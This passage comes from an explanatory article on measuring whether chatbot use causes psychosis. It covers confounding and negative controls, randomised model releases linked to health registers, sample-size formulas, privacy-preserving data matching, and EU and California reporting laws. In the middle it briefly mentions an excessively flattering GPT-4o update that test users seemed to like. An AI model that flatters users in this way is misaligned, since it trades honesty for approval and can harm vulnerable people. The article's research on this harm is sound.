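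The difference in the first row amounts to 180 cases, but heavy use may not have caused them all. Chatbots don't generally cause fractures, so the second row suggests that heavy users differ in other ways. Perhaps more of them drink or are poor. The third row is more worrying because the people who would later use ChatGPT heavily were already developing psychosis 1.5 times as often in 2021, before it existed.

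If the same background differences raised heavy users' risk by a factor of 1.5 in 2026, these users would have had 450 cases even if chatbots had no effect. The excess then falls from 180 cases to 30, and the adjusted rate ratio is 1.6/1.5, or 1.07. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.3, so the data no longer show that chatbots had any effect. Correcting by the ratio for broken bones instead leaves an excess of 120 cases.

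Both corrections could be wrong. People who became psychotic in 2021 may have turned to chatbots later because of their illness. That would raise the ratio for 2021 without affecting people who first fell ill in 2026, so the correction would remove too much. The correction based on broken bones removes too little, because broken bones are unrelated to a family history of psychosis and so miss some of the confounding. For the same reason, a ratio of 1.0 for broken bones wouldn't show that the two groups were comparable.

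Existing surveys contain some rough negative controls. In Buck and Maheux's data, psychosis-risk symptoms were correlated with using AI for emotional support (r = 0.33), but also with using it to automate tedious tasks (r = 0.15). Automating tasks seems unlikely to cause paranoia, so part of the first correlation probably reflects a general difference between heavy and light users, or some people's tendency to choose high answers to every question. The rest might be an effect of emotional conversations, or distressed people might just be more likely to look for comfort.

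*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found almost no association between overall frequency of AI use and depressive symptoms (β = −0.016). Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (β = 0.039), but the association was stronger for programming or debugging (β = 0.057). Programming students may be under more stress, or may sleep less, for reasons unrelated to AI. Unless researchers can explain why the association is stronger for debugging than for companionship, they have little reason to treat the companionship figure as a measure of harm.

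## Randomised releases linked to health records

Technology companies often run A/B tests, in which a random share of users gets a new feature or model first and the rest, who get it later, serve as a control group. With enough users, the two groups are similar on average. They also live through the same seasons and news, unlike users before and after a release that reaches everyone at once. These tests still compare one version with another, rather than AI use with no AI use.

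Companies mostly use these tests to measure what happens inside the product, such as ratings and how often people come back. OpenAI tested the excessively flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small number of users before releasing it, and later said those users seemed to like it. OpenAI couldn't have learned from this test whether any of them were hospitalised, because it has no hospital records.

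In 2010, Facebook took part in an experiment that linked a randomised release to outside records. On the day of the congressional elections, it showed about 60 million American adults a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. About 600,000 randomly chosen users saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) checked public voting records for about 6.3 million users and found that the message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). A similar study of psychosis would be harder, because health records are much more difficult to obtain than voting records and psychosis is far rarer than voting.

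### How many users a trial needs

If researchers expect d cases in each of two equal groups, or arms, the smallest rate ratio they have an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

exp(2.8 × √(2/d))

The square root is the standard deviation that chance alone produces in the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. A true effect of exactly that size would reach the threshold only half the time, so researchers add 0.84 to raise the chance to 80%, for a total of 2.8.

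The table uses the usual incidence of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 person-years.

| Assumed trial | Expected cases per arm | Smallest detectable rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million users per arm for a month | 177 | 1.35 |
| 1.5 million users per arm for a year | 399 | 1.22 |
| 80 million users per arm for a month | 1,773 | 1.10 |
| 25 million users per arm for a year | 6,650 | 1.05 |

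Halving the detectable effect takes about four times as many cases. A bigger control group helps only a little if few people get the new version. If 8 million users had the new version for a month and 152 million didn't, the detectable ratio would fall from 1.35 to 1.24, and an unlimited number of controls would lower it only to 1.23.

ChatGPT has enough users for any of these trials, but nobody has health records for 160 million people worldwide. The second row is more realistic. A country of about ten million people with national health registers, such as Sweden, might have three million users whom researchers could include. A trial of that size would expect about 400 cases in each arm and could detect a ratio of about 1.22.

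Suppose that trial found equal numbers of cases. The 95% interval for the rate ratio would run from about 0.87 to 1.15, so the new version could still raise incidence by up to 15%. Among 60 million users, a 15% increase would mean about 2,400 extra cases a year. The result wouldn't show that the new version was harmless, but it would be far more informative than the small trials described earlier, in which less than one case of psychosis would be expected in total.

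The same trial would be worse at detecting an effect on suicide. At the American rate of 13.7 per 100,000, researchers would expect about 206 deaths per arm and could detect a ratio of about 1.32. They could detect much smaller relative increases in common outcomes. If 1% of users visited an emergency department for a mental health problem each year (an assumed figure), each arm would include 15,000 such users, and researchers could detect a ratio of 1.03.

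### Delays, switching and shared households

A month is probably too short to detect an effect on psychosis. If the new version raised risk by 30%, but only after three months of use, a one-month trial would miss the effect. Over a year, the average risk ratio would be about 1.22, which is at the limit of what a trial with 1.5 million users per arm could detect. Many patients also take months to reach a doctor, so researchers should keep checking the registers after the trial ends and count people whose symptoms began during it. A year-long trial also requires the company to keep the control group on the old version throughout. Companies sometimes do this for months with a small "holdback" group to measure long-term effects on use.

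People won't all stay with the version they are assigned. Some will dislike it and move to a competitor, and others will reach the other version through a second account. As with GPT-5's arrival, researchers should still compare everyone according to the original assignment, even though this makes real effects look smaller. If the new version raises risk by 30%, and 80% of one arm and 10% of the other actually use it, the measured ratio is

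(1 + 0.3 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 1.20

Detecting 1.20 takes about twice as many cases as detecting 1.30.

Two people in one household may have different versions. If the one with the new model stays up all night using it and keeps the other awake, some of the model's harm reaches the control group. The company can avoid this by giving everyone in a household the same version. That would barely affect the trial's precision, because households are small and psychosis is rare, but companies often don't know who lives together.

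Assigning whole towns would also capture effects that spread between friends, including to people who don't use the chatbot, but it could reduce precision much more. The number of people needed is usually multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people in each town and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike people in the same town are than people in different towns. With 10,000 users per town, even an ICC of 0.0001 would double the number of people needed.

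### Matching the lists without reading the chats

To compare illness between the arms, researchers need to know which version each person was assigned and whether that person fell ill. They don't need to know what anyone wrote. One arrangement would work like this:

1. Before the release, the company and researchers publish the outcomes they will count and how long they will follow people.
2. The company sends a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, a list of users with their identifying details and an arm labelled only A or B.
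3. The statistics office matches the list to the population register, replaces names with random codes and destroys the original list.
4. Inside a secure computer system, analysts link the codes to dates of diagnosis.
5. The office releases only totals for each arm, and leaves out any total small enough to identify someone.

The company would never learn which of its users fell ill, and the health authorities would never see a chat.

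Matching would be difficult because many accounts contain only an email address and perhaps a false name. If the office could match only 60% of users, the expected number of cases would fall from about 400 to 240 per arm, and the smallest detectable ratio would rise to 1.29. Random assignment should make missing matches equally common in both arms, so they wouldn't normally create a false difference. But the results would apply only to people who gave accurate details, who might be less vulnerable than other users. Links to the wrong person would also make a real effect look smaller.

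The study of Facebook's voting message combined data without a third party. It first put people into random anonymous groups, so that neither side could learn what any individual had done. The same method might work for health records, but it adds noise, which is a bigger problem for rare illnesses.

### How Sentinel checks medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already studies health records from many organisations without gathering them in one place. Its Sentinel system began as a pilot, Mini-Sentinel, in 2009. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question about a drug, Sentinel's coordinating centre sends the same program to each organisation. The organisations run it on their own computers and generally send back totals.

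An early test of the FDA's Mini-Sentinel system concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. The agency soon received many reports of serious bleeding, some of it fatal. Warfarin also causes bleeding, but doctors had prescribed it for decades and may have seen less reason to report the bleeding. The FDA used Mini-Sentinel to compare new users of each drug, and said in 2012 that bleeding did not appear to be more common with dabigatran. Publicity and novelty had probably increased the number of reports, and they may have done the same for reports of AI psychosis.

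That comparison wasn't randomised, and a later study changed part of the result. The later study, which the FDA reported in 2014, covered more than 134,000 older patients in Medicare, the government's health insurance scheme. Those on dabigatran had fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain than those on warfarin, but more serious bleeding in the stomach and intestines. Insurers have records of which drugs they paid for, but medical records don't show which chatbot version someone used, so a chatbot equivalent of Sentinel would need lists from the companies showing which version each user was assigned.

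### Access to data under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is the law most likely to give outside researchers a comparison group. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. The extra duties that come with this designation apply by January 2027 and include assessing risks to users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

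It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while most people mainly use ChatGPT for conversations that may not involve a web search. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. This matters here because a person who believes a chatbot is divine may never use the search function.

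The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) suit this kind of research well. They list A/B test results and records of individual users' activity among the data that researchers can request. Regulators can require a secure computer system for sensitive data, and companies shouldn't stop researchers from combining company data with other sources. A company can't automatically refuse a request for commercial reasons, but it can ask for stricter conditions. Most of this comes from the regulation's introductory recitals, which guide how regulators read the rules but don't create duties.

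The process has been slow so far. The European Commission (2026) reports that by 19 May 2026 the national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes one team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. About 80 working days later, the team learned that it had failed five of seven criteria, including proof of its independence from commercial interests. At that pace, researchers who applied for ChatGPT data on the first working day of 2027 would get an answer in late April.

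Sources disagree about whether anyone has obtained data under Article 40(4). Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate Google. But Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*, reports that Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, said in a talk on 16 September that regulators had not approved any such application. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received data. Weller also said that the companies' catalogues of available data were superficial, so researchers may have to guess which tests a company has run.

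If a request succeeded, OpenAI could supply the assignment lists and the amount of use, but the diagnoses needed for the numerator would have to come from health registers under separate permission. Article 40(4) also doesn't let researchers make a company run a trial or keep its control group waiting for a year.

### Incident reports and California's counts

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, originally from 2 August 2026. In July, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 will probably apply to few systems until then, and an ordinary chatbot may not count as high-risk anyway.

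Article 55 imposes a separate, more relevant duty. According to the law firm Freshfields, it requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The deadlines are 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death is enough to require a report.

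These reports would provide a poor numerator, since a company can report only the cases it hears about and suspects. They would be much more useful if the company recorded which arm of a random release each person belonged to. Suppose it received 30 reports from one arm and 12 from another of the same size. The ratio would be 2.5, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 4.9. Even if families reported only one case in fifty, the ratio would be right as long as they were equally likely to report in both arms. Reporting rates might differ if one version kept clearer records or told users how to complain.

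The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbot companies, starting on 1 July 2027, to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data. The law defines a companion chatbot by whether it can meet a user's social needs, so it could cover general chatbots as well as apps like Replika.

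The reports count referrals, not cases of harm or people, and the law forbids including identifiers or personal information, so nobody could use the reports to work out how many people received referrals. The total would also rise if a company got better at detecting suicidal messages. The reports don't have to include the number of users.

California added more rules for children in September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A California Senate press release on one of the bills, Adam's Law, listed mandatory independent audits and an incident reporting mechanism under the Attorney General. According to a CalMatters bill summary, audit reports that the Attorney General obtains would be confidential. The reports might help the state enforce the law, but outside researchers couldn't use them to estimate a rate.

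| Legal route, December 2026 | Numerator | Denominator | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 40(4), for ChatGPT from January 2027 | No, needs health records | Yes | Yes, if regulators grant access to A/B tests |
| AI Act Article 55, systemic-risk models | Suspected cases only | No | No |
| AI Act Article 73, high-risk systems (main duties postponed) | Suspected cases only | No | No |
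| California's SB 243, first reports due from July 2027 | Referrals, not people | No | No |

None of these provisions explicitly requires companies to keep the assignment lists from random releases. A rule to keep them securely for several years would cost little and would let researchers study illnesses that appear long after a release. If companies delete the lists, researchers will be unable to make the comparison, even if a later law gives them access to company data.

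### Consent and privacy

Facebook faced strong criticism in 2014 after researchers revealed that it had altered the news feeds of nearly 690,000 users to see whether their moods changed. Few of the users knew they were in an experiment. Chatbot users might object in the same way, especially if researchers then looked up their diagnoses.

One reply is that the company was going to release the new model anyway, so giving it to a random half of users exposes nobody to a version the company wouldn't otherwise have released. People often still dislike experiments. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that many people who accepted either of two policies for everyone objected to a random comparison of the two. That reaction is understandable but hard to defend, since releasing an untested model to everyone is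 also an experiment, and nobody can learn much from it without a comparison group.

This reply covers the release but not the use of health records. Nordic countries often let researchers use registers without asking each person, if the authorities approve. A chatbot study should still tell users about the linkage and let them opt out before the company assigns versions. If 10% opted out, the trial would be slightly smaller but the two arms would remain comparable. The arms might start to differ if people could leave only after learning which version they had.

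Some privacy risks remain even if the study excludes chats. The assignment list reveals who uses a chatbot, which some people might want to hide from an employer or partner, and even a secure system could be breached. These risks are good reasons to destroy the names quickly and collect only the data the published plan requires, but weaker reasons to forbid the research, because statistics offices already hold more sensitive information about the same people.

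### Keeping people on a less safe model

If the company thinks its new model is safer, keeping half the trial's users on the old one for a year might harm them. In the earlier example, where every input was assumed, the new model prevented 54 cases a year among 60 million users. At that rate, the delay would cause one or two cases in a control group of 1.5 million. If bad responses were much more dangerous and the new model prevented 1,080 cases a year instead, the delay would cause 27. The trial would probably still miss the effect, because a 7% fall is well below what it can detect.

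It would be wrong to hold back a model for a year when there is already strong evidence that it handles crises better. Random delays are easier to justify when a change could help or harm, such as a warmer personality or a longer memory of past conversations. An independent board could check the totals during the trial and stop it if one version was clearly worse. Checking repeatedly, the board would need a stricter statistical threshold than it would for a single check.

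Safety rules can also prevent companies from keeping a control group. California requires companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Mills Rodrigo reports that disclosure rules of this kind are untested. A company can't withhold the reminder from a random half of those users in California, but it could in a state without such a rule. Lawmakers would want to know if the reminders made no difference or annoyed children into turning to other apps.

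### Who publishes the results, and what people stop saying

Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, has warned that AI companies tend to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes him when discussing OpenAI's weekly figures on signs of mental illness. A company could run twenty linked trials and publish only the three that went well, knowing that a published rate ratio above 1 might appear in lawsuits.

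The statistics office should therefore publish all results itself, whatever they show, and keep a public register of every trial. Researchers who get data under the DSA must already commit to publishing their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). Companies may refuse to join a voluntary scheme on these terms. JCOTS concluded from the history of social media that voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective. This suggests that lawmakers would have to make at least part of the scheme compulsory.

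If users heard that researchers were linking a chatbot to hospital records, some might stop confiding in it and others might avoid telling a doctor about their symptoms. If both arms got the same notice and reacted the same way, the comparison between versions would still be valid, but people could lose help they needed. A clear statement that no chats leave the company would reassure some of them. Researchers could test the wording beforehand by showing different notices to random groups and asking people whether they would stop seeking help.

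Companies might also become less open. If a high referral count in California's published totals makes a chatbot look dangerous, its maker has a reason to refer fewer people to crisis services. Comparing actual illness between randomly assigned groups would weaken that incentive, because a company couldn't improve its result by failing to notice people in distress.
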